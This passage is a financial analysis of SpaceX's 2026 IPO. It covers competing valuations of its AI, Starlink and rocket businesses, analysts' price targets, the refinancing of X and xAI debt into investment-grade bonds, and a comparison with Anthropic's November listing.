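Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, arrived at a much higher figure. In April, before the prospectus came out, Damodaran, in *To Trillion(s) and Beyond*, estimated the size of each division's market in 2036, SpaceX's share of it and the profit margin. Damodaran (2026), in *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation*, then updated the numbers from the prospectus. Together the two posts give roughly this picture:

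| 2036 forecast | Revenue, $ billion | Operating margin | Operating profit, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 70 | 45% | 32 |
| Starlink | 120 | 60% | 72 |
| AI | 160 | 25% | 40 |
| Businesses that don't exist yet | 50 | 30% | 15 |

On the updated numbers, SpaceX's businesses were worth $1.22 trillion and its shares about $1.3 trillion, or roughly $100 each.

Damodaran concluded from the prospectus that xAI wanted to compete for business customers, so he raised his forecast of AI revenue from $80 billion to $160 billion. He also cut the margin from 45% to 25% because the prospectus showed how expensive AI services were to deliver. Together, the changes raised AI's forecast profit only from $36 billion to $40 billion, and SpaceX would have to invest far more to earn it.

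AI provides about a quarter of the 2036 profit in the table. A quarter of $1.22 trillion is around $300 billion. This is probably an upper limit for AI's value in this model, because AI needs more investment per dollar of profit than Starlink does.

Part of the gap with Morningstar comes from the discount rate. Damodaran started at 8.37%, and a dollar due in 20 years is worth nearly a fifth more at that rate than at 9.3%. Brian DeChesare, who teaches financial modelling, found another reason in Damodaran's forecast of total revenue. *SpaceX IPO Update* puts that forecast at $420 billion for 2036, twice the $211 billion in DeChesare's own model.

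DeChesare preferred Morningstar's approach because it spelled out different scenarios, which is a little unfair to Damodaran, who ran 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions in April. The median valuation was $1.29 trillion. The range included $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion, though a buyer at those prices would have had little left to gain.

Cape Fear Advisors made a better criticism in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, pointing out that the model sets the chance of SpaceX failing as a company at zero. If that chance were 5% and nothing could be recovered, the businesses would be worth about $60 billion less.

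### The $28.5 trillion market

In its prospectus, SpaceX estimates its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, nearly the size of the US economy. That figure covers everything customers might spend in a year on the kinds of products SpaceX sells, and AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of it.

Damodaran wrote that the estimate "borders on fantasy" and guessed that it counted most of the operating expenses of every business in the world. He put the AI market at $3 trillion to $4 trillion. He noted that inflated market estimates are normal in Silicon Valley. Uber had claimed a market of $5.7 trillion in its prospectus, and Airbnb had claimed $3.4 trillion in its own.

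A revenue forecast depends heavily on the assumed size of the market. AI revenue of $160 billion would be 4% to 5% of the market Damodaran estimates, but the same share of the prospectus's market would be more than $1 trillion a year. Some of the banks that sold the IPO repeated the prospectus's claim about market size to their clients. William Blair's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp Research Initiation* called the market the largest of its kind in human history, and the same page warned of a possible conflict of interest.

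### What was left for AI at the offer price

At $135 a share, SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion. About $86 billion of that was cash raised in the IPO, and before the sale the company had roughly $7 billion more debt than cash. The share price therefore valued its businesses at about $1.69 trillion. Subtracting a value for Starlink and the rockets gives the implied value of AI and anything else.

| Basis for valuing Starlink and rockets | Their value, $ billion | Left over, $ billion | Share of the $1.77 trillion |
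|---|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues, at $40 a share | about 530 | 1,160 | 66% |
| Morningstar, 2 June | 611 | 1,080 | 61% |
| Damodaran, divided by 2036 profit (estimate) | about 800 | 890 | 50% |
| The February merger terms | 1,000 | 690 | 39% |
| All of Damodaran's $1.22 trillion | 1,220 | 470 | 27% |

The last row makes the deliberately extreme assumption that AI contributed nothing to Damodaran's total. It still leaves $470 billion for AI, almost twice the value set for xAI in the merger four months earlier. To justify the offer price without giving AI any value, an investor would have had to value Starlink and the rockets at about 450 times their combined operating profit for 2025.

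Most independent estimates of the AI business's value were far below the amounts left over. Morningstar's were $170 billion and $203 billion. Cape Fear Advisors thought SpaceX's position in AI could justify a valuation of $500 billion at most. Breaking Into Wall Street, DeChesare's training company, produced values from $18 billion to $350 billion, depending on the assumptions.

Besides AI, the amount left over includes hopes for Mars, the premium some investors pay for Musk and any effect of the shortage of shares. Owens and colleagues kept AI at $16.50 a share and described the remaining $72 as the price of an option on SpaceX's future projects, such as chip factories and Mars colonies. But Damodaran said AI was the biggest reason his estimate was lower than SpaceX's, according to Herald Business' *Gap stems from AI unit valuation*.

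The result also depends heavily on which shares are counted and at what price. Excluding the shares that Musk hasn't earned yet takes about $180 billion off every row. At the closing price on 31 July, every row would have been about $350 billion lower than at the offer price. The last row would then be $120 billion, less than half the merger price for xAI, while the first would still be more than $800 billion. So we can't tell from the July slump whether investors thought xAI was worth more or less than the price Musk's companies had agreed in February without knowing what they thought Starlink was worth.

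### Sceptics and supporters

The short seller Jim Chanos objected that xAI was turning into a chip-rental company, "a commodity business" that public markets value far lower. At the offer price, the $1.16 trillion in the first row was more than 360 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. It was still about 38 times the segment's annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which included the rental income.

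Michael Burry, the hedge fund manager, wrote that nothing in the prospectus suggested SpaceX was worth $1 trillion, "let alone $2 trillion". Damodaran used the same prospectus and got $1.3 trillion, so Burry's rejection of even $1 trillion was harsher than a careful reading required. Damodaran thought sceptics of a young company should argue about the size of its markets and its profit margins. He rejected the idea that losses, cash burn or a high price relative to revenue are reason enough to avoid one.

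Supporters had an answer to Chanos. The analyst Horan, quoted in *The first Wall Street firms are out with their SpaceX recommendations*, saw data centres on the ground as an interim step towards data centres in orbit, and as a possible backup if the orbital ones failed. On this view, SpaceX was the only AI company that owned every stage of the business, from the models to the rockets. In the same article, Pierre Ferragu of New Street Research forecast a net profit from 2027 and revenue of $195 billion by 2030.

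SpaceX made a profit in the third quarter of 2026, sooner than Ferragu expected, which supports his optimism about the next few years. The improvement came from renting out chips on the ground, so it provides little evidence for or against orbital data centres.

As of June, the computing contracts didn't close the gap either. DeChesare estimated that the Google contract and the purchase of Cursor might add $50 billion to $100 billion to SpaceX's value under very generous assumptions. His model already included a large increase in rental income.

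### The banks' targets

The banks that had sold the IPO had to wait 25 days before publishing research on it. In early July, 17 of them set price targets, which are forecasts of where a share will trade in 12 to 18 months. Tully reported that the median target was $225, while the shares were trading at about $160. Stifel had the lowest, $190, and Raymond James had the highest, $800, which it expected the shares to reach by 2031.

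Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026) gave a consensus price target of about $247 among the analysts that FactSet tracks. A single target of $800 could account for most of the difference between that figure and the median.

The $225 target is for 15 months out, so it has to be discounted before it can be compared with Morningstar's estimate that a share is worth $63 today. At Morningstar's discount rate, the target is worth about $200 today, which is still more than three times Morningstar's estimate.

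At $225 a share, SpaceX would be worth about $3 trillion. Tully calculated that the company would need annual profits of about $200 billion by 2034 for new buyers at that price to earn a modest 10% a year. No company was making that much when the targets came out.

Jay Ritter, the IPO specialist who had been unimpressed by the first-day rise, thought the banks were copying each other. He told Tully that they seemed to take the current price and add a big increase like everyone else's to avoid standing out. Fourteen of the 17 price targets were between $200 and $250. Tully himself accused the banks of a conflict of interest, noting that they had shared about $500 million in fees and had just told their clients that the shares were a great deal.

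Damodaran predicted in April that SpaceX would get far more "buy" recommendations than "hold" or "sell" ones, and that analysts would pick whichever comparisons justified their recommendations. In July, FactSet found that 80% of recommendations were "buy" or the equivalent.

The banks' revenue forecasts add to the suspicion. Before the IPO, Goldman Sachs privately projected revenue of $474 billion in 2030. Morgan Stanley forecast $330 billion for 2030 and $3.4 trillion for 2040. Both 2030 figures were far above Ferragu's $195 billion, and Goldman's exceeded even Damodaran's forecast for 2036. Yet Goldman's price target was $205, well below Morgan Stanley's $300. Goldman may have changed its forecast by July or assumed lower profits, but the targets clearly weren't based on expected revenue alone.

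That same disagreement is also the best evidence against copying. Goldman and Morgan Stanley led the offering together, yet their targets were about $1 trillion apart in total value (Cabili, 2026, *Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley split on SpaceX stock by $1 trillion*). Banks that worked on the same deal had also seen much of the same information, which would make their targets similar even without copying.

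Underwriting fees can't explain all of the analysts' optimism. New Street set a price target of $165 before trading began, when the underwriters were still barred from publishing. That was well below the banks' targets but still 22% above the offer price.

The banks also warned that delays to Starship could cause the forecasts to be missed (Troise, 2026, *Wall Street banks are sky-high about SpaceX, but investors remain cautious*). Despite its $300 target, Morgan Stanley expected SpaceX to have no positive free cash flow before 2035.

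Investors who were cautious about Musk's companies have missed gains before. The Star's *SpaceX hailed as the next industrial platform* (2026) reports that Tesla had about as many "hold" as "buy" ratings for much of its first year of trading, and more "sells" than "buys" as recently as 2020. Its shares soared anyway. Tesla's success is weak evidence about SpaceX, but it helps explain why few analysts wanted to be pessimistic.

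### After the summer and autumn results

After the August results, JPMorgan raised its 2027 revenue forecast by 64%, to $123 billion, according to 杨's *高盛之后，摩根大通也上调SpaceX目标价*. But it also raised its capital expenditure forecast for that year from $128 billion to $196 billion, and expected SpaceX to burn about $108 billion in cash. Its price target rose by only 7%, from $225 to $240. Goldman raised its target to $220.

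The optimists' revenue forecasts have been closer so far. In June, Owens and colleagues forecast AI revenue of $15.7 billion for 2026 in all three of their scenarios. The AI segment took in $10.9 billion by the end of September, including $7.6 billion in the third quarter, so it will pass their figure unless revenue falls by more than a third in the fourth quarter. In their No Go scenario, AI revenue shrinks to $7.7 billion a year by 2035, about the same as the segment's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

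Morningstar's valuation has changed much less than its revenue forecast would suggest. After the October results, *SpaceX Earnings* (Owens, 2026) raised the estimate from $62 to $70 a share, or by about $105 billion for the whole company. Owens called the ground-based data centres a success story but lowered his expectations for the long-term return on AI investment, because he doubts that demand for computing will exceed supply forever.

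The main disagreement now is over future rents. JPMorgan had assumed that SpaceX could charge $11 to $16 per watt of computing capacity, while 杨 reported that Musk thought the next generation of Nvidia chips could bring in $30 to $50. The banks' revenue forecasts could prove too low if Musk is right, but if Owens is right, SpaceX is building most of its capacity just before rents fall.

SpaceX shares traded at $132.01 on 4 December, nearly twice Owens' estimate. They would have to rise 70% to reach the banks' July median price target, which was for the second half of 2027.

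## What lenders and bond buyers accepted

At either $63 or $225 a share, SpaceX was worth far more than it owed, and a lender would receive the same interest. Someone lending to it in June therefore didn't have to decide which price was right.

Suppose Acme borrows $100 million for five years at 6%. The lender gets $6 million a year and then the $100 million back, even if Acme's shares rise tenfold. If Acme fails, the lender might recover $40 million and lose $60 million. With a 2% chance of failure each year, the expected loss is 2% × $60 million, or $1.2 million a year. The lender therefore has to charge at least 1.2 percentage points more than it could earn on safe government bonds. That margin is called the spread:

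minimum spread = yearly chance of default × share of the loan lost in a default

Lenders also have more reason than shareholders to dislike cash burn. When a company spends its cash on chips, its shareholders may end up with a much more valuable business, but its lenders are left with a claim on a company with less cash and with chips that will be nearly worthless in five years.

### The debts that came with X and xAI

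At the end of 2025, X and xAI owed $17.5 billion in loans and bonds, on terms given in SpaceX's *S-1/A*.

| Debt | $ billion | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| X floating-rate loan | 6.5 | Benchmark + 6.5 points |
| X fixed-rate loan | 6.0 | 9.5% |
| xAI secured notes | 3.0 | 12.5% |
| xAI fixed-rate loan | 1.0 | 12.5% |
| xAI floating-rate loan | 1.0 | Benchmark + 7.25 points |

The X loans financed Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, and the banks that made them couldn't sell them to investors until 2025.

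xAI borrowed its $5 billion in June 2025. Orders came to only 1.5 times the amount on offer, although xAI was paying around 12%. The average US junk bond, from a company that rating agencies consider risky, yielded 7.6% at the time, according to Catenaa's *Musk’s xAI Closes $5 Billion Debt Deal Despite Modest Demand* (2025). If lenders expected to recover 40 cents on the dollar, a spread of 7.25 points would cover a 12% chance of default every year. They probably thought the risk was lower than that, because a spread also pays for uncertainty and for holding debt that is hard to sell.

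After the merger, these debts immediately put SpaceX in technical default on a credit line from its own banks, even though it hadn't borrowed anything on that line. The banks waived the default on 2 March 2026, and on the same day SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until a company can arrange longer-term funding. Wang and French (2026) revealed the loan in April in *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing*.

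The bridge loan paid off all five debts in the table. Its interest rate was 4.58% at the end of March, and it cut yearly interest roughly in half, to about $900 million, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*.

The loan's terms show what the banks were relying on. SpaceX could not sell Starlink. Its debt, after subtracting most of its cash, could not exceed 3.75 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. If it hadn't repaid the loan from other sources within six months of the IPO, it had to repay it with the IPO money.

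### Who bought the bonds, and at what price

SpaceX replaced the bridge loan with bonds less than two weeks after listing. Quartz (2026) reported that it had hoped to borrow $20 billion but raised the amount to $25 billion. Only large institutions could buy the bonds in the US, whereas small investors had bought about 20% of the IPO.

| Repayment due | Amount, $ billion | Yearly interest rate |
|---|---|---|
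| 2031 | 7.0 | 5.35% |
| 2033 | 6.0 | 5.65% |
| 2036 | 6.0 | 5.875% |
| 2046 | 2.5 | 6.6% |
| 2056 | 3.5 | 6.65% |

The average rate is 5.855%, or about $1.46 billion of interest a year.

Only about $5 billion of this was new money, because the other $20 billion repaid the bridge loan. Without the bonds, SpaceX would have had to repay that loan from the IPO proceeds, so the bond sale left it with $20 billion more to spend on data centres.

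The 2036 bonds paid 1.4 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds, which was about 0.4 points more than the average for similarly rated debt, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). Quartz put the gap with Intel's bonds at roughly half a point. If SpaceX paid an extra 0.4 points on all $25 billion, investors' doubts cost it $100 million a year, the amount it spent on capex every 12 hours in the second quarter.

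Orders for the bonds peaked at close to $90 billion, the figure most headlines gave, but had fallen to $73 billion by the time the banks set the final terms. That was 2.9 times the bonds on sale, compared with an average of about four times for highly rated bonds in 2026. Some investors probably left because the banks had lowered the interest on offer. The Next Web's *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale* reported that the spread on the 2056 bonds fell by about a quarter of a percentage point during the sale.

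Demand was strongest for the bonds due in 2031, which exposed buyers to Musk's plans for only five years. Buyers of the 2056 bonds had to consider what SpaceX might be in 30 years.

### Why the agencies called it a safe borrower

A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Its top ten grades are called investment grade, and many large investors buy little debt rated lower. On 18 June, Moody's gave SpaceX Baa1, Fitch gave it the equivalent BBB+ and S&P gave it BBB, one notch lower, all with a stable outlook (Reuters). Baa1 is the eighth of Moody's ten investment grades. That rating put SpaceX level with Starbucks and Lowe's and two notches above Tesla, according to Herald Business' *Moody's assigns Baa1, S&P gives BBB*.

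The agencies gave much the same reasons. SpaceX dominates rocket launches and had carried more than 80% of the mass launched to orbit worldwide since 2023. Starlink had 12 million subscribers paying monthly, and the company had plenty of cash.

Starlink's second-quarter surplus of $1.2 billion was about twice the group's interest bill of $0.63 billion. The rocket business normally used up that money, but in an emergency SpaceX could slow Starship and use it to pay its lenders.

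Lenders could also regard much of the cash burn as optional. AllMind's *SpaceX receives BBB+ rating from Fitch for notes offering* reports that Fitch described the negative free cash flow as "elective". If SpaceX stopped building data centres, most of the burn would stop too. That would disappoint shareholders who had paid for rapid growth, but it would not hurt bondholders.

AI played some part in the ratings. Euronews (2026) reported that Moody's cited computing contracts with Anthropic and Google worth a combined $75 billion. That figure was generous, since customers could reportedly leave on 90 days' notice and SpaceX counted only $14.1 billion as contracted sales. Moody's also warned that the company relied heavily on Musk.

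Some investors thought the rating agencies had been too lenient. Sal Naro of Coherence Credit Strategies said in a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) that they were giving SpaceX "a lot of leeway" for things that hadn't happened yet. According to the same article, Nvidia received its first Baa1 after 16 years as a public company, when it had little debt and more than $1 billion of free cash flow. SpaceX got the same grade within a week of listing, with what Moody's called "sustained negative free cash flow".

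S&P expected SpaceX to burn cash until 2030. It also expected the company's debt, adjusted for cash and leases, to climb from almost nothing to $132 billion in 2028. According to AllMind, Fitch's target is debt of two to three times yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The two agencies may define debt differently, but at three times earnings, $132 billion of debt would require earnings of $44 billion a year. In the third quarter, SpaceX was earning roughly $26 billion a year on a similar measure. Starlink probably can't grow fast enough to supply the rest by 2028, so the AI business would have to.

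### From 12.5% to 5.35%

xAI's 12.5% notes and SpaceX's 5.35% bonds are easy to compare because both ran for about five years. On $10 billion, the first rate costs $1.25 billion a year and the second costs $535 million, so the saving is $715 million a year. The xAI notes even gave lenders a claim on specific assets, which the SpaceX bonds did not.

SpaceX also had to pay a $1.5 billion charge for repaying the old debts early. Those debts had cost about $1.8 billion a year, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*. At the new average rate, the same $17.5 billion costs about $1 billion a year, so the savings will cover the charge in around two years.

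It would be a mistake to read the drop in rates as lenders coming to believe in AI. SpaceX estimated that xAI's 12.5% notes were worth 5.8% more than their face value at the end of 2025, which implies a yield of about 10.9%. So less than a quarter of the fall from 12.5% to 5.35% had happened while xAI was still borrowing on its own. (The true figure may be a little higher, because xAI's right to repay early limited how far the notes could rise.)

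Much of the remaining fall came with the bridge loan in March. xAI had raised $20 billion from shareholders in January, which helped, but its losses were growing and Anthropic had not yet signed its contract. The biggest change was the borrower. SpaceX now owed the money, and it had Starlink's income and an upcoming IPO. The effect of this change was somewhat smaller than the bridge loan suggests, because short loans are usually cheaper and the banks could hope to earn fees from the IPO.

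SpaceX's accounts also suggest that borrowing against AI alone was still expensive. In November 2025, an xAI subsidiary sold some of its AI equipment to a related party (one with ties to the company or its insiders) and leased it back, a deal that accountants treated as a loan. SpaceX's debts to related parties grew from $4.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in June, and it owed $327 million in interest on them for the second quarter. Even if SpaceX had owed the full $13.3 billion all quarter, the interest rate would be 9.8% a year. Related parties don't always charge market rates, so this is weaker evidence than a public bond sale, but the rate is well above what bond buyers accepted from the company as a whole.

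### Did the bond market disagree with the stock market?

SpaceX's shares lost more than $600 billion in value in the three trading days before the bond sale. Investors still offered to lend the company three or four times what it had asked for.

At the end of June, SpaceX had $39 billion of debt and finance leases, and the stock market valued the company at about $2 trillion. If the shares had fallen by 90%, the company would still have been worth about $200 billion, five times what it owed, so bondholders would probably have been paid even though shareholders had lost most of their money. Grant Nachman of Shorecliff Asset Management described another difference between the two groups in a Bloomberg article that Treasury & Risk republished: "The equity market owns the upside, bondholders don't".

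The two markets also moved in the same direction, but by very different amounts. By late on 25 June, the new bonds had lost about $305 million relative to Treasuries, according to Alliance News' *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation* (2026). That is 1.2% of their value. By a rough estimate, buyers were asking for another 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points of interest a year. Nvidia's new bonds had also slipped, so some of the weakness may have come from investors buying a lot of technology debt in a short time.

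A bigger danger for bondholders is that SpaceX will borrow much more. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance* (2026) states that the bonds rank equally with its future unsecured debt. If the company failed after borrowing another $100 billion on the same terms, the June buyers would share whatever was left with many more lenders. Expecting more bonds also gave investors a reason to wait for the next sale.

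### How long $100 billion lasts

SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. Cape Fear Advisors, citing the rating reports, noted that the company had committed to keep $25 billion of its cash idle, which leaves $75 billion to spend.

| Rate of cash burn | $ billion a quarter | Quarters from $100 billion | Quarters from $75 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 8.2 |
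| April–June 2026 | 16.0 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| July–September 2026 (estimate) | 13 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| October–December plan (estimate) | 30 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The last row uses the midpoint of SpaceX's planned capex range, $37.5 billion, and assumes that operations bring in $7.5 billion, a little more than in the third quarter.

When SpaceX sold the bonds, investors knew only the January–March burn rate. At that rate, the money would last more than two years, even without the idle $25 billion. SpaceX had roughly $87 billion left after the third quarter, and the October plan would reduce that to about $57 billion by the end of December. Excluding the idle $25 billion, SpaceX would have $32 billion, enough for about one more quarter at the same pace. It also has to pay EchoStar up to $8.5 billion in cash for radio spectrum, probably in November 2027.

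That would bring SpaceX back to investors by spring 2027, unless its revenue grows as fast as it forecasts. It expects revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion in the first quarter of 2027, about $20 billion more than in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that increase turned into cash, its quarterly cash burn would fall by about $10 billion.

This is less of a risk to bondholders than it appears from the table. SpaceX doesn't have to repay any of the June bonds until July 2031. In the third quarter, its estimated cash from operations, before interest, was almost ten times its interest bill. Without Anthropic's rent, it would still have been about four times that bill.

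### The Bank of England's warning

Lenders had other AI debt to worry about besides SpaceX's. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, twelve times what SpaceX had sold in June. The Bank of England warned in July about AI companies' complex and opaque debt, according to Radio Royal. In late November, it warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said this made trouble in one area more likely to spread.

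Anthropic's rent is an example of this circular financing, because Anthropic pays it partly with investors' money and SpaceX uses it to help pay bondholders. A fund that holds bonds from SpaceX and several cloud companies may therefore be less diversified than it looks, because the same shortage of money for AI could hurt all of them.

The rating agencies were also reassured by SpaceX's ability to sell more shares if it ran short of cash. In the kind of crisis the Bank described, investors might stop buying AI companies' shares and bonds at the same time, which would force SpaceX to cut its spending.

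## What happened when Anthropic and OpenAI followed

Stock investors were still buying new AI shares in November 2026, when Anthropic's IPO raised $93.5 billion, more than SpaceX's had. Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a higher price. EMARKETER had expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to follow SpaceX in the autumn, but OpenAI put off its listing until 2027.

### Encouragement in June, a warning in July

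Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June, and OpenAI also filed confidentially early that month, both before SpaceX's shares had traded. A confidential filing does not commit a company to going public, and Anthropic said its filing gave it the option to do so, depending on market conditions. So SpaceX's debut could still affect whether and when the two companies went public, and at what price.

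SpaceX's IPO drew far more orders than it could fill, and the shares rose 19% on their first day. Two days before trading began, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to expect an IPO "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). By late July SpaceX's shares had slumped, and EMARKETER reported that the fall had dampened hopes for upcoming listings.

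Neither the June debut nor the July slump was much use for predicting whether the two companies would list that autumn. The debut would have led people to expect both listings, and the slump would probably have led them to expect none.

### More shares at a higher price

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and later proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 on 18 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a third more than the $61 billion the original proposal would have raised at the middle of its price range.

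Anthropic's banks raised both the price and the number of shares and still found buyers, which is clearer evidence of demand than SpaceX's fixed-price sale.

But banks sometimes set a low range so that they can beat it. In October, media reports had put Anthropic's target valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, and the final price valued the company at the bottom of that range. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, still found it "too rich for our tastes" (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

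The underwriters then bought another 147 million shares, which took the total to $93.5 billion. In a private sale, seven companies bought $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Anthropic (2026) named them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All seven make chips or sell cloud computing, so they could get some of their money back through orders from Anthropic or its suppliers. This makes their purchases weaker evidence of investors' tolerance for cash burn than the public sale.

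Vonk (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic goes public* that Anthropic's valuation depends on which shares are counted. The usual figure of $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price implies about 18.1 billion shares. But Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, cited a market value of $999.5 billion when the shares traded at $75.61, which implies only 13.2 billion shares. With that smaller share count, Anthropic was worth $1.1 trillion at the offer price.

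The smaller count may leave out non-voting shares, which mostly belong to business partners. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google owns about 14%. Together, those stakes are close to the 27% gap between the two counts. Employees' unexercised options could also explain part of the gap.

### Anthropic and SpaceX compared

The table's figures are for each company's last quarter before its IPO, unless another period is given. Anthropic's accounts are from its prospectus, as reported in two Fortune articles, Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The valuations use the larger share count for Anthropic and include Musk's unearned shares for SpaceX.

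| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter | Jan–Mar 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue growth over a year | 12% (AI segment) | More than 1,000% |
| Operating loss | $1.94 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | 41 cents | 3 cents |
| Net loss | $4.3 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Cash burn | $9.1 billion in the quarter | About $10 billion since 2021 (estimate) |
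| How it set the price | Fixed in advance | Range, then raised |
| Value at the offer price | $1.77 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Part of the company sold in the IPO | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Small investors' share of the IPO | About 20% | Up to 20% |
| First-day rise | 19% | 17% |

The limit of 20% for small investors at Anthropic comes from Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

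Most of Anthropic's net loss, which makes it look far worse than SpaceX, came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Suppose Acme borrows $100 million from a lender who can swap the loan for 10 million shares. If the shares rise from $10 to $50, the lender's claim is worth $500 million. Acme then records a $400 million loss, even though it has paid out none of that money and its business may be doing very well.

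Anthropic's notes caused $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026, and most of its third-quarter loss. The $104 billion loss for the nine months therefore mostly reflects how quickly the company's value rose. Its operating loss for those nine months was $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or about 4 cents per dollar of revenue, though *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) called the company "nowhere near profitable".

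Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Operating costs rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, turning a $974 million operating profit into a loss. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long contracts. The costs also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

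### Who was burning the cash

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after using up $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025, so Elliott was describing it poorly when he said in July that the AI companies were burning money at an unconscionable rate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion. If both figures are right, Anthropic had burned about $10 billion in five years, less than SpaceX did between April and June.

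SpaceX's operations also brought in cash in the first half of 2026, about $3.4 billion, but the company spent $28.5 billion on equipment and buildings. Anthropic mostly rents its computing power, so its suppliers pay for the data centres and Anthropic pays them over time. Much of the cash burn behind Anthropic's models therefore appears in the accounts of companies like SpaceX.

Anthropic's shareholders took on a different risk. The company had committed to spend about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the November sales added roughly $118 billion before fees. Together these would cover about 30% of the commitments, and the rest has to come from customers, lenders or more share sales.

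The IPO shows that investors would fund a fast-growing company with very large future bills. It is weaker evidence on whether they would fund a pure AI company with heavy losses, because Anthropic's operations were close to breaking even.

### A fall below the offer price within a week

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) put the company's value at more than $2 trillion at that price. The shares closed at $97.17, leaving investors who bought at the open down 13% and those who had received shares in the IPO up 17%.

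The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% on Anthropic's first day of trading. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that worries about AI pushed US share indexes to seven-month lows. A general loss of faith in AI companies should have hurt Anthropic more than almost any other company, yet its shares closed 17% above their offer price. But that price had been set the evening before, so part of the rise was the usual IPO discount.

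| 2026 | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Offer price |
| 19 November | $97.17 | First close |
| 24 November | $81.91 | First close below the offer price |
| 30 November | $106.45 | Up 15.9% in a day |
| 3 December | $121.04 | Record close |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | Down 5.5%, after a record high of $124.17 |

Anthropic took four trading days to close below its $83 offer price, compared with almost five weeks for SpaceX. Its shares fell as low as $75.61 on 24 November (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). The cause was unclear, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026), although options trading was heavy that day.

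The price may have fallen quickly because more shares were available. Nearly all of SpaceX's earlier owners had to wait before selling, but Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). The banks had also bought all their extra shares from Anthropic by 20 November, so they probably had no need to support the price by buying in the market.

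AiSeek's news summary *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the 30 November close and a low of $73.85 the week before. The recovery was as abrupt as the fall, with the shares rising 68% from that low to their high on 4 December without any new quarterly accounts. As with SpaceX in June, neither extreme is a reliable measure of investors' considered opinion of AI spending.

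Index funds don't explain much of the rise either. Nasdaq announced late on 3 December that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, under the same fast-entry rules that had helped SpaceX, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). The shares had already gained 8.3% that day. Some investors had probably bought early, because the rules were public. The fund buying estimated in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) equals about 4.4% of the shares sold in the IPO, the same proportion as for SpaceX.

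Anthropic's shares fell on the morning of 4 December, as recorded in 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX also fell that day. At the previous day's close, Anthropic was 46% above its offer price and SpaceX about 3%, yet the market valued both at a little over 30 times their annualized third-quarter revenue. SpaceX had started at about 95 times its 2025 revenue, so its sales had to triple just to support its IPO price.

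### Why OpenAI waited

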